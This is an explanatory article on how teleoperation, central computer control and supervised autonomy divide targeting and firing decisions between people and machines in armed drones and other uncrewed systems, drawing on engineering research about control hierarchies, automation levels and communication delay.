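# Teleoperation, central computer control and supervised autonomy in lethal systems

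## What do teleoperation, central computer control and supervised autonomy mean?

Teleoperation, central computer control and supervised autonomy are three ways of directing machines with nobody aboard. In teleoperation, a person steers the machine from a distance over a communication link and decides each movement. Under central computer control, one computer decides what many machines should do and sends them commands, and a person may or may not approve its choices. In supervised autonomy, the machine senses, decides and acts by itself, while a person sets its task, watches it and can step in. Much of the engineering behind these methods comes from nuclear laboratories, the deep sea and space flight. Armed forces now apply it to lethal systems such as armed drones, robotic ground vehicles and the automatic guns that defend warships.

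The person involved is called the "operator" in all three, which obscures how different the jobs are. One operator moves a joystick continuously, while another may do nothing for hours.

### The control loop

Any machine that adjusts to its surroundings runs a control loop: it senses, decides, acts, and then senses again to find out what the action did. For example, an undersea vehicle might have to stay two metres below a sheet of ice. A sonar measures the distance, a pilot or a program compares the reading with two metres and picks a thruster setting, and the thrusters push. The cycle then repeats, because the ice drifts and the currents shift. Engineers say that whoever or whatever turns the measurement into the next command "closes" the loop. If the thrusters run for ten seconds on a fixed instruction, with no new measurement to correct them, the loop is open.

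"Decide" has the thin meaning here that engineers give it, so a program that picks the next thruster setting decides, and so does a thermostat. Some lawyers dislike the word when the machine is a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, objects to it in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), arguing that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack, whatever technical tasks the machine performs. That objection is about law and responsibility, and the engineers' sense is enough to show where a person is in the control loop.

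In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance, watching what its sensors show and adjusting the controls in response. *Design of Nereid-UI* (Bowen, Yoerger and colleagues, 2014) describes an 1,800-kilogram vehicle for exploring the underside of polar ice, which a pilot aboard a ship can drive from up to 20 kilometres away. The only physical connection is an optical fibre that carries high-definition video to the pilot and control signals to the vehicle. The fibre is a quarter of a millimetre thick, according to *HROV Nereid Under Ice*, from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, which built the vehicle. If the fibre breaks, the vehicle is cut off from the person making the decisions.

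In central computer control, a program replaces the pilot and usually controls several machines. *Coordinated Control of an Underwater Glider Fleet*, by Leonard, Paley and colleagues, describes how a research team used ten underwater gliders to measure the sea off Monterey Bay in California in August 2006. The gliders were slow vehicles about two metres long that moved by changing their buoyancy. A single computer at Princeton University steered six of them for 24 days straight. Each glider surfaced about every three hours, fixed its position by satellite, sent in its measurements and collected new instructions. Every time a glider surfaced, the program predicted where and when each one would next come up, given the currents, and then computed new waypoints for the whole group. The rule for setting waypoints was reactive, so if a strong current slowed one glider, it cut the inside of its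 curve to make up distance, and its neighbour swung wide to avoid overtaking it.

A team of scientists discussed the results in an online control room, voted, and changed the pattern that the gliders were to follow. These changes were planned for about every two days, or about a dozen times over the 24-day run. Six gliders surfacing every three hours would surface more than 1,100 times in that period, and the scientists did not set the waypoints that followed each surfacing. Each glider was therefore under remote control nearly all the time, although no person was controlling it in the ordinary sense. Leonard and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the design, which was that it needed regular contact between the gliders and the shore. Putting the coordination on board would have removed that need, but the gliders had little means of sensing one another over so large an area, and the specialised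 software would have needed long trials at sea.

In supervised autonomy, the machine makes the decisions and the person has a more limited link to it. The under-ice vehicle can also work this way. If its fibre fails, the operators send commands by sound through the water to an on-board program called the mission executive, which brings the vehicle back towards the ship while they follow its progress. At 20 kilometres the acoustic link carries between 20 and 300 bits per second, compared with roughly a billion for the fibre. That is enough for short commands and replies but far too little for the live video that operators would need to steer by eye, so the program has to control the vehicle from moment to moment.

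### Sheridan's definitions, and where they came from

Much of the engineering vocabulary goes back to Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, he defined teleoperation as extending a person's ability to sense and manipulate to a distant location. Confusingly, the "teleoperator" is the machine, which includes at least sensors, arms and hands, a vehicle to carry them, and communication channels to and from the human. Telerobotics is "a form of teleoperation" in which the person acts as a supervisor. The supervisor tells a computer about goals, constraints, plans and contingencies, and receives reports on progress and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. The distant machine carries out the task using those instructions and its own sensing. Supervisory control means mostly the same thing,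 except that the machine can be nearby, as when a foreman supervises a factory robot through a window.

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, distinguished two senses of supervisory control. In the strict sense, the computer itself closes the loop through its sensors and the outside world, so it can respond to new information with "only blanket authorization" from the supervisor. The broader sense also covers a computer that just condenses data into a readable display, or that turns a brief order into detailed movements without checking the results as it goes. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that the two can look identical to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer. This matters for weapons because an operator at a console may not know whether a distant machine is carrying out an old order or reacting to something it has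 just detected.

They also broke the supervisor's job into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene where necessary, and learn from the result for the next plan. Their simplest example of intervening is a lift with automatic doors, where the operator only has to notice a passenger about to step in as the doors begin to close and press the "door open" button.

This way of thinking took about twenty years to develop. Crude remote machines for earth-moving and construction existed before 1945. Around that time Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, built the first modern "master-slave" arms, mechanical linkages that copied an operator's hand movements inside a sealed "hot cell" so that the operator could handle radioactive material from outside. Electrical and hydraulic drives soon replaced the cables and tapes, and closed-circuit television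 let the operator sit any distance away. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown that a delay in the link badly disrupts manual control. The Surveyor lunar lander demonstrated the problem on a real mission. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control as a way around it, in which the operator sends the distant machine a goal and the machine makes the fast corrections itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the analysis to undersea work and compared systems by their degree of automation, which led to the numbered scales of automation in use today.

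The usage of these terms has never settled. In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remotely operated ground robots, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) follow Sheridan in calling supervised autonomy "the highest level of teleoperation". Below it they place direct teleoperation, where the robot does only what the operator commands; "safeguarded" teleoperation, where the robot refuses commands that would, for example, drive it into a wall; and shared control, where the operator gives a direction and the robot works out the movements. They treat these as points on a continuum. People who write about weapons tend to separate remotely controlled weapons from autonomous ones, so the same robot can be teleoperated in the roboticists' sense and autonomous in the lawyers' sense.

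### In, on and out of the loop

In 2012, Human Rights Watch defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). With a human *on* the loop, a person oversees a process that otherwise runs automatically. Definitions of *out of* the loop differ slightly. DiNapoli takes it to mean that humans are absent, while Just Security, an online forum on law and security, describes machines whose human users are unable to intervene. Someone who can watch the screen but has no working stop button is out of the loop on the second definition and arguably not on the first. The second definition is more useful because a person who can only watch has no control over the weapon.

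The first two phrases refer to two settings of the machine. In consent mode, the machine proposes an action and waits until a person approves it. In veto mode, it acts unless a person stops it in time, like the lift doors. Military writers call these "management by consent" and "management by exception", as in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a body of air-power specialists that works with NATO. If the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a failed radio, the weapon fires in veto mode but not in consent mode.

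Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* summarised the on-the-loop weapons in Scharre and Horowitz's *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) as weapons that can fire without human approval but whose *future* firing a human can stop. Scharre and Horowitz had in mind weapons that must fire faster than a person can react. A human may be able to stop such a weapon only after its first shot, which is too late for anyone that shot hits.

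DiNapoli argues that the image of the loop suited simple, linear systems and is no longer useful. The gliders lend some support to that view. Leonard and colleagues describe their arrangement as "human-in-the-loop" decision making, which was true in their sense of the term, since scientists kept revising the pattern. A weapon run on the same plan would not qualify under the Human Rights Watch definition, because no human command preceded any particular move. Each glider's own steering, the Princeton computer's planning and the scientists' deliberations formed at least three nested loops, so "in the loop" is unclear unless the loop is specified. The distinction between consent and veto is clearer, because it applies to one action at a time and can be settled definitely for each.

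### The two functions that matter in a weapon

A modern weapon contains dozens of control loops, and most of them trouble nobody. An autopilot that keeps a drone level in a crosswind raises no moral question that a ship's autopilot does not. For this reason the ICRC has urged governments to concentrate on what it calls the critical functions, selecting a target and attacking it, and to leave autonomy in movement or navigation aside. Its 2025 paper adds that "locking on" to a target that someone has already chosen does not make a weapon autonomous either. What does is that, once a person has switched the weapon on, readings from its sensors trigger the use of force by matching a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. (Whether this is the right legal definition is still under negotiation.)

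Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore has little to do with mobility or clever software. A land mine counts, even though it is crude. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles at close range, can also count because it searches for and detects threats by itself. It entered operational service in 1980, according to Sari (2026). A drone that takes off, flies a hundred kilometres and returns without help does not count if a person picks each target and orders each shot. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use are supervised in real time by an operator who can intervene, and the operator of a ship-defence gun of this kind can cancel or suspend an attack.

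The two critical functions, selecting a target and attacking it, can also be split between a computer and a person. In consent mode, the computer selects the target and a person gives the order to attack. Under central computer control, the machine that selects the target may also be in a different place from the drone that carries the explosive. If nobody approves the computer's choice, no person has selected the target, even though the drone only followed an order.

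### Changing arrangement in mid-flight

How a drone is controlled depends on which software is running and which link is working, and both can change in seconds with no change to the aircraft. During one flight, a pilot might steer the drone through takeoff, hand over to an autopilot for the long transit, take back control near the target, and then lose the radio link to jamming, leaving the on-board program to continue or turn for home.

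The under-ice vehicle's designers planned its dives in much this way. The pilot steers it down over the fibre. If the fibre breaks, the operators direct it by sound, and with few exceptions the vehicle moves purposefully on its own only if the acoustic system fails too. If the fibre survives, the pilot brings the vehicle up into a pool of open water, switches to a radio link with a range of about a kilometre, cuts the fibre and steers to the recovery crane. Bowen and colleagues chose to keep a person in command for as long as any channel could carry commands. Designers with other priorities could have had the vehicle act alone as soon as the fibre broke.

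The division of control between human and machine also changes with the difficulty of the task. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) predicted that operators would act as monitors, controllers and supervisors at different times. It also reported trials in which experimental army vehicles covered a total of 600 kilometres. The vehicles drove themselves for 93 percent of the distance at one site and 96 percent at another, but for only about 88 percent of the time. People took over for one to three minutes at a time, and progress was evidently slower while they were in control.

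The most important change for a weapon is losing its communication link, and the effect depends on the mode it was in. A drone that needs an operator's consent to attack holds its fire, because it can no longer receive that consent. A drone in veto mode, which attacks unless an operator stops it, continues to select and attack targets with nobody able to intervene, unless its designers made it stop when the signal is lost.

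## Where are decisions made when a central computer commands the machines?

Suppose twelve armed drones, each with a camera and one small missile, are searching 36 square kilometres of farmland for rocket launchers. After twenty minutes, drone 7 films a vehicle under some trees. Before a missile can hit the vehicle, someone or something has to classify it, choose to attack it, pick a drone for the attack and release the missile at the right moment. When a central computer is in command, some of these decisions are made aboard the drones, some at the computer and some by people, some of whom finished their work months earlier. Engineers describe these decisions as a control hierarchy, a chain of levels that runs from a commander's goal through plans and routes down to motors and triggers.

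### From the commander's goal down to the motors

*4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) describes an unusually detailed control hierarchy for the US Army's robotic vehicles. It has eight levels and deliberately copies the army's chain of command, from battalion headquarters down through company, platoon and section to the single vehicle, with three more levels inside the vehicle. Each level runs its own control loop, in which it gathers sensor data, keeps a map, compares possible plans and sends orders to the level below, which breaks each order into smaller steps. Lower levels make shorter plans and keep maps that cover less ground in finer detail.

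The table below applies this scheme to the twelve drones. Albus and colleagues give their timings as examples for ground vehicles, so a fast aircraft would probably need shorter ones.

| Level | Decision in the example | How often the design revises it | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Destroy launchers in this area, keep clear of the village | Every 30 minutes to 2 hours | Orders from above, intelligence, supplies, maps 30 to 100 km across |
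| Allocation of tasks | Which drone searches which strip | About every 5 minutes | Position and condition of each drone, maps about 10 km across |
| Route | Where each drone flies next | Every minute for waypoints, every 5 seconds for the path between them | Terrain, obstacles, neighbours, maps from 500 m to 2 km across |
| Target selection | Whether the vehicle becomes a target | About every minute, or sooner if something turns up | Coordinates and features of possible targets, the commander's rules |
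| Firing | Where to point the missile and when to release it | Every 50 milliseconds for aiming | The target's track, an authorisation |
| Motor control | Fin angles, motor power, the release switch | Every 5 milliseconds | Positions, forces and switch settings |

A single motor controller can issue 1.44 million commands in the two hours between revisions of the battalion's plan. No person could send that many, and a radio link is poorly suited to carrying them, so motor control stays on the drone in every arrangement, including teleoperation.

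Target selection is the awkward level because it needs information from both headquarters and the drone. In this design the battalion and company commanders define the rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may open fire, and their headquarters hold most of what the army knows about the area. The picture of the vehicle comes from drone 7's camera. If software aboard the drone selects the target, it has a current picture but perhaps an old account of the area, in which the farm beside the trees is still empty. The central computer would have the fuller account, but its picture arrives by radio and may be small, blurred or a minute out of date.

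People also make part of the selection long before the flight. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, give the example of sending a group of robots to look for "red things" and form a protective boundary around them. Somebody first has to program what counts as a red thing. For the twelve drones, somebody has to turn "rocket launcher" into features that software can find in an image, and set the threshold for a match. The person who set it loosely enough to admit a lorry carrying pipes made part of the decision about drone 7's vehicle months in advance.

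Albus and colleagues connect the operator's console to every level of the hierarchy, so that an operator can change priorities, verify a target, authorise a weapon or take over the steering. An officer who sets the drones' goal and a pilot who steers them with a joystick both control the drones, but they make different kinds of decisions. An operator can check little at the lowest level, because the controller that closes the release switch works with positions, forces and switch settings and has no data on what the missile will hit.

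Albus's *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* describes a system in which orders and status reports pass only between a superior and its subordinates, forming a tree, while information can pass between any two units. Drone 7 can therefore send its picture directly to drone 4 even though it has no authority to order drone 4 to attack. The tree makes it easy to trace who gave an order, but the unit that gave it may not have made the decision. If drone 7's software labels a tractor as a launcher, and every level above relies on that label, drone 7 has in effect made the decision without giving an order.

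Albus reported that engineers had more or less fully built only the three lowest levels on the army's Demo III test vehicles, and that the sensing side was less complete. The vehicles regularly crossed more than a kilometre of rough country without human help. This is good evidence that the design works for driving, but it is not evidence about the upper levels, where the software would allocate tasks and select targets.

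### Four ways to organise the group

In *Commanding the Swarm*, the defence analyst Scharre (2015) lists four ways to organise a group of robots: one central controller, a hierarchy of controllers, voting among the machines, and simple local rules. A hierarchy divides the decisions but does not specify which machine makes each one.

All twelve drones report to one central planner. When drone 7 reports a detection, the planner compares every drone's position, fuel and missiles. It might send drone 4 to attack, keep drone 7's camera on the vehicle and redraw the other ten drones' search strips to close the gap. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, where a centre coordinates the aircraft and pilots fly them.

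In a hierarchy of controllers, three squad leaders might each command three other drones. Drone 7's leader checks whether its own squad has a missile and refers the matter to a higher controller only if it finds none.

Voting can take the form of an auction. Drone 7 announces the vehicle, the others bid the time they would need to reach it, and the drone with the shortest time gets the job. Under local rules, nothing assigns the job. Each drone might keep a set distance from its neighbours and fly towards any drone that has started circling, until two have joined it. Drones 4 and 9 would then reach the vehicle because they were nearby.

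These structures need very different amounts of radio communication. Scharre points out that central planning needs high bandwidth, since data have to reach the planner and instructions have to come back. An auction among twelve drones could take thirteen short messages without images: one announcement, eleven bids and one award. That assumes every drone can hear every other. If each pair had to negotiate separately, twelve drones would need 66 two-way links and a hundred would need 4,950. Drones following local rules watch one another instead of sending messages, so an enemy has no messages to jam, though fog could still block their cameras' view.

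A central planner is also an obvious target. Losing it can cripple the whole group, and an enemy who hijacked it would control all twelve drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a partial remedy called succession of control, in which a fixed rule, such as the lowest tail number or the highest altitude, determines which drone takes over. Only drones that carry the necessary computer can do so. In a hierarchy of controllers, losing a leader endangers one squad. Groups that coordinate by voting or local rules have no single point of failure, although an enemy can still destroy or capture individual drones.

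The order reverses when a person wants to know why something happened. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rate central control as more predictable because people give detailed orders and the controller passes them on in one step. They write that predicting a group run by local rules becomes "incredibly difficult" even for engineers who know exactly what each robot can do. They present these ratings as relative rankings, based on interviews and published research rather than measurements, and they devised the attributes themselves.

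An investigator would want to be able to reconstruct a decision after a strike as well as predict it before the flight. A central planner's log could show which reports came in, which drones the planner compared and what it ordered. If the drones used an auction, the record is spread across the memories of twelve drones, one of which may have crashed. If they followed local rules, there may be no moment at which drone 4 was chosen. Even under central control, a log might show that image software scored the vehicle at 0.94 as a launcher but not what in the picture produced the score.

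Perdix, a group of 103 small drones that the US military released from aircraft, shows how the person's job changes. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, when the Air Force began testing it, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plans existed, because the drones worked out their own paths as they flew. The planners had to learn to ask for a box of airspace instead. With a box, they know where the drones cannot go, but not why a drone went to a particular spot inside it.

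Scharre expects a central planner to find a good plan for the group sooner, while Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect decentralised groups to act sooner on an order. The two accounts seem to disagree about speed, but they are probably describing different delays. One computer with all the data can divide 36 square kilometres sensibly among twelve drones more quickly than the drones can themselves, but a drone that meets a sudden threat loses time if it has to query that computer first.

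Scharre thinks the best group would switch between structures, using bandwidth when it is available and deciding locally when it is not. The twelve drones might run under a central planner until an enemy jams the radio, then hold auctions among themselves. That would be sensible engineering, but the operator would be unsure which process had sent drone 4 to the vehicle.

### One attack under three arrangements

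The next table shows how the attack proceeds under teleoperation, central computer control with one person approving attacks, and decisions made on board with a supervisor who can veto them. The drones in the last arrangement are assumed to coordinate by auction.

| | Teleoperation | Central computer, one approver | On-board decision, veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and limits | Commander | Commander | Commander |
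| Who searches where | Commander and operators | Central computer | The drones |
| Route | Each drone's operator | Central computer | Each drone |
| Is the vehicle a target? | Operator watching drone 7's video | Computer proposes, approver accepts or rejects | Drone 7's software, unless the supervisor objects |
| Which drone attacks? | Operators agree among themselves | Central computer | The drones |
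| Order to fire | Attacking drone's operator | Approver, through the computer | Attacking drone, if no veto arrives in time |
| Motor control | On board | On board | On board |
| Sent to the drones | Continuous steering, then a fire command | Waypoints, tasks, an attack order | Goal, limits, any veto |
| Sent back | Live video | Positions, detections, a picture of the vehicle | Status, notice of an intended attack |
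| Link fails before the order to fire | No attack; drone circles or flies home | No attack; drone finishes its task or flies home | Attack goes ahead, unless the drone needs a live link to fire |

A drone that can fire only while its link is live still falls short of consent mode, because the link lets the supervisor object but doesn't require their approval.

Designers can also divide the decisions between people and machines. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an arrangement in which a person picks the target and authorises the whole group to attack it, and the drones choose which of them should attack based on their distance and payload. In CODE, a project of the US military's research agency DARPA, the aircraft recommended actions, and a supervisor could approve them, refuse them or send the group to collect more data, which matters a good deal when, for example, a tree hides half of a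 vehicle.

The middle column does not show that central control with an approver depends on two links. If the link between the computer and the approver fails, the search continues and detections pile up without approval. If the link between the computer and drone 4 fails after the attack order has gone out, nobody can call off the attack. The approver consented to an attack on the scene as it looked in the picture, but the approval still stands if a farmer then walks up to the vehicle.

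In the army design, Albus and colleagues assumed that vehicles would have only occasional contact with their superiors, over a narrow and unreliable channel. They therefore gave each vehicle a "surrogate chain of command", a copy of the software for the section, platoon and company above it. When the link fails, the copy estimates what those superiors would have ordered, and the vehicle follows the estimate. Each vehicle can also take over a superior's duties if necessary.

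This arrangement is attractive for routes and search strips, because a jammed drone can keep doing useful work. With weapons, the designers have to decide whether the copy may also replace the person who approves attacks. If it may, a radio failure moves the group from the middle column of the table to more autonomy than the right-hand column describes, because the drone then decides whether to attack and nobody can veto it.

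### A drone with no autonomy in a system with a great deal

Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics used 1,218 drones, a world record at the time, according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli. They describe the drones as having "zero percent decision-making autonomy" because an external computer commanded each of them. People had planned the choreography in advance, so the computer had little to decide either.

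Drone 4 could follow commands just as closely as a drone in that show. Under central computer control, it receives waypoints, flies to them, receives an attack order and releases its missile. It steadies itself in the wind but chooses no task or target. An inspector who took it apart would find a radio, an autopilot and a release switch, and could not tell from them whether a choreographer or a targeting program had sent the commands. If nobody approves the computer's choices, the system as a whole is autonomous, and a legal definition based only on the drone would not capture that autonomy.

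Whether a system is remotely controlled or autonomous does not depend on whether its planner is on the ground or in the air. Suppose that engineers copy the planner from a van on the ground into drone 1. It takes the same reports, runs the same program and sends drone 4 the same order. It reaches the decision in the same way, and people have as much say in it as before. Location matters for practical reasons, because a planner in the air may keep working when the enemy jams the link to the ground, while a planner in a van is much easier to switch off.

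Adding an approver reduces the system's autonomy, but less than it first appears. The drones may film thousands of objects in an hour, and the computer proposes one. The approver can reject that proposal, but cannot tell that the computer passed over a real launcher in the next field, or that a second picture of the same vehicle showed hay bales. The six gliders off Monterey worked under a similar division of decisions, but a poor choice by the computer there meant losing only some data about the sea.

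### Putting a number on automation

Engineers have long wanted a compact way to describe such divisions of labour. The best-known is the ten-level scale of Sheridan and Verplank, which later writers usually give in roughly this form:

1. The person does everything without the computer's help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
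6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its program so determines.
10. It decides everything and acts regardless of the person.

The central computer that needs a person's approval is at level 5, and the on-board decision that a person can veto is at level 6. Teleoperation is at level 1, or at level 2 or 3 if the software marks possible targets on the operator's screen. An "on the loop" weapon that a person can stop only after its first shot is at level 7 for that shot.

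In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work of a human and machine into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In the version with an approver, the drones aim their own cameras and the software classifies what they film, so the first two functions are highly automatic. Level 5 describes only the third function, selecting an action. Once the approver agrees, drone 4 flies the attack by itself, so the last function is also highly automatic.

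A deeper objection is that even four numbers don't show who depends on whom. Suppose two approvers both work at level 5, where the computer acts only with a person's approval. One watches live video from drone 7, can order another pass, and knows that a farm cooperative uses the lane. This approver has independent information, and the system depends on them for knowledge that the software lacks. The other sees the word "launcher", a score of 94 percent and a button. This approver depends on the computer for every fact about the vehicle, and so cannot check the computer's identification against anything else.

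Shneiderman (2020) raises another objection to the single scale. Placing human control and computer control at opposite ends of a line makes any increase in automation look like a loss of human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high automation and high human control together. The first approver's system shows that this is possible, at least for one vehicle at a time, since the search is almost wholly automatic and the approver still has the means to judge the result. Another objection is empirical. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to their fellow human-factors researcher Kaber, agree with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real-life observations.

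In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan replies that critics ask too much of the scale. He and Verplank proposed it to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not, and never intended the original report as a design guide. He adds that a taxonomy of levels can take many forms. This fairly answers people who complain that the scale does not tell them what to build, but it also suggests the scale's limits when the machine is a weapon. The scale clearly shows whether an attack can happen without a person's approval, which is worth knowing. It was never meant to show whether the person had any basis for approving, so an army that certified a system as "level 5" would have told the public very little about the second approver.

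### Software that commands mixed groups

When Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020, robot swarms were still in development and demonstration, and they knew of no validated way to command one flexibly at scale. By 2026 the US armed forces were paying for this kind of software as a separate product. On 19 November the Department of War announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The program is meant to let one operator direct different kinds of uncrewed vehicle across several domains, such as air and sea. It began on 13 January with a challenge in which companies developed and demonstrated software that could work with any maker's vehicles. The department wants the software partly to help it use cheap, expendable drones in large numbers.

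Software of this kind takes over the levels of the control hierarchy just below the goal, turning "search this area" into twelve strips and twelve routes. In an interview with Army AL&T, *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre recommended much the same division, with people "at the mission level" and robots performing discrete tasks. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps run the department's work on uncrewed systems, said that the Orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and cuts the operator's workload.

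Those two claims are somewhat in tension. Software could lighten the operators' load without taking over any decisions if it only improved the display, but software that assigns tasks to a mixed fleet has to make choices that operators used to make. "At the center" could describe someone who approves every attack, someone who can veto attacks, or someone who set the goal an hour ago, and these are very different jobs. Experiments can test how many vehicles one person can manage, but it is disputed whether the software merely carries out that person's decisions.

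Other purchases show the same trend. *Palladyne AI begins AFRL contract to integrate autonomous defence systems* (Singsit, 2026) reported in July that Palladyne had started work for the US Air Force Research Laboratory on coordinating autonomous systems. *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security* (Peck, 2026) described a search for groups of AI-controlled drones to protect air bases. Guarding a base is one of the easier jobs for such a group, because the area is fixed and the defenders know it well. None of these reports covers performance in combat, so they are evidence of what the armed forces want to buy but give little evidence of how well it works.

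In June the Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first drone "wingmen", uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, while six other companies were to compete to develop the autonomy software, according to *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026). Because the aircraft and the software come from different suppliers, the Air Force could in principle change which decisions the pilot makes and which the drone makes by installing new software, without altering the aircraft.

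## Why do armed forces hand decisions to machines?

Armed forces give decisions to software for several reasons, including a shortage of operators. The reason engineers have studied longest is the limits of the communication link. A person steering a distant machine must receive pictures and send commands, and either can arrive late or not at all. Delay comes mostly from distance and processing, and it affects a robot arm in orbit as much as an armed drone. In war, the enemy often causes interruptions. Delay and interruption do the most damage near the end of an attack, when steering has to be most precise.

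### Move, then wait

*Teleoperation With Time Delay* (Penin and Matsumoto, 2002) gives a minimum round-trip signal time of 0.4 seconds to low Earth orbit, which relay stations and computers lengthen to between 5 and 7 seconds. Distant crews control many large military drones through a satellite about 36,000 kilometres up. Each command travels up to the satellite and down to the drone, and the picture showing its effect returns the same way. At the speed of light, the full trip takes nearly half a second, excluding processing time. A car travelling at 54 kilometres an hour moves about seven metres in that time.

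Ferrell ran the first experiments on this problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1962. His subjects worked a simple remote hand, which could move in two directions and grasp, while he delayed what they saw by up to about three seconds. They moved the hand in steps rather than steering it continuously. They made each move open-loop, without visual feedback, then stopped and waited to see where the hand had ended up before moving again.

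People did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take. In simplified form:

T = T₀ + N × (d + r)

T is the completion time with delay and T₀ the time without it. N is the number of waits, d is the delay, and r is the operator's reaction time, about 0.2 seconds. A task that takes 6 seconds without delay and needs eight waits takes 6 + 8 × 1.2 = 15.6 seconds with a one-second delay. With a 3.5-second delay it takes 6 + 8 × 3.7 = 35.6 seconds, most of it waiting.

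More precise tasks require more waits. Ferrell found that the number of waits rises linearly with the logarithm of the distance to be moved divided by the permitted error. Moving 16 centimetres to within one centimetre gives a ratio of 16, or four doublings of one. A tolerance of half a centimetre gives five doublings, and a quarter of a centimetre gives six. Each halving of the permitted error therefore adds about the same number of waits. Each wait lasts the full delay, so the time needed for a given movement grows linearly with the delay. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay* (2019) reports the same linear growth for robots moving along a straight path.

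### Black's experiment

Ferrell's remote hand was so rudimentary that his result might not have applied to real equipment. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) tested it on a full master-slave arm that copied the operator's arm and hand movements. He produced the delay by running a single tape from the recording head of one video recorder to the playback head of another, 26.25 inches away. At 7.5 inches per second, the tape took 3.5 seconds to travel that distance.

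Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easy and a fiddly version. Each student did every version ten times with a delay and ten times without, for 360 trials in total. Nobody told the students how to cope with the delay, but all three alternated between moving and waiting.

The tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay as they did without it, though this ratio depends on the length of the delay. Average completion time rose almost linearly with the average number of waits, as Ferrell's formula predicts, and each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds.

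Black also timed the parts of each task separately. With the delay, carrying the object across took a smaller share of the total time, and the final positioning took a larger share. For the plate, the size of the hole made no clear difference when the students could see what they were doing in real time, but the smaller hole was significantly harder with the delay. The delay also made completion times less predictable.

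The students also had to hold the control arm still during each wait, and Black noticed that even breathing could make it drift. Sometimes they pressed the jaws into the table without knowing it, and wasted several rounds of moving and waiting before they found out why nothing moved. Three students in a laboratory are a small sample, but the main result matches Ferrell's and has a simple explanation. Fine movements need more corrections than coarse ones, and the operator has to wait after each correction.

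### When the target will not wait

An operator can wait out a delay when handling something that stays still, such as a block on a table. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study meant to help surgeons operate at a distance, twelve men steered a robot arm through a course of eight small gates. Once the delay passed about 1.5 seconds, they began pausing between movements, which took longer but kept the arm close to its path. The experimenters then set a 90-second limit and used beeps to show when the arm should pass each gate. Under that pressure, accuracy tended to fall substantially when the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, and some of the men couldn't finish in time.

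A remote operator who moves the machine and then waits for the picture is more accurate but slower. That slowness matters more for weapons than for handling blocks and pegs, because a pilot chasing a lorry has no time to wait and a fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air.

Even much shorter delays do some harm. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues had ten volunteers steer a simulated robot along a route with delays from zero to half a second. Speed and accuracy first worsened significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds, although the volunteers' brain activity had begun to change between 100 and 200. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) reports that cutting the delay below about 100 milliseconds brings little further gain. The exact thresholds depend on the task and the equipment, but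 for steering by eye, a link that responds within a tenth of a second is probably close to as good as a person can use, while a delay of a second or more is a serious handicap.

### Letting a computer do the fiddly parts

If fine movements cause most of the trouble, an obvious remedy is to have a computer at the far end make them. *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) describes a simulation in which a pair of fingers had to pick up a block and put it in a hole. The operator could steer the fingers throughout or use three automatic routines, which grasped and lifted the block, searched for the hole, and lowered and released the block. Steering had no effect while a routine ran, but the operator could switch the routine off.

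The routines eased the operators' burden more than they saved time, and operators needed more training to use them. Operators also tended to want a picture while a routine was running, to stay confident that it was doing what they had intended. McCandlish found that showing the scene only intermittently did not seem to impair performance, and suggested that several operators might take turns on one video channel. That is encouraging about brief interruptions, but his experiment used a block rather than a target that tries to escape.

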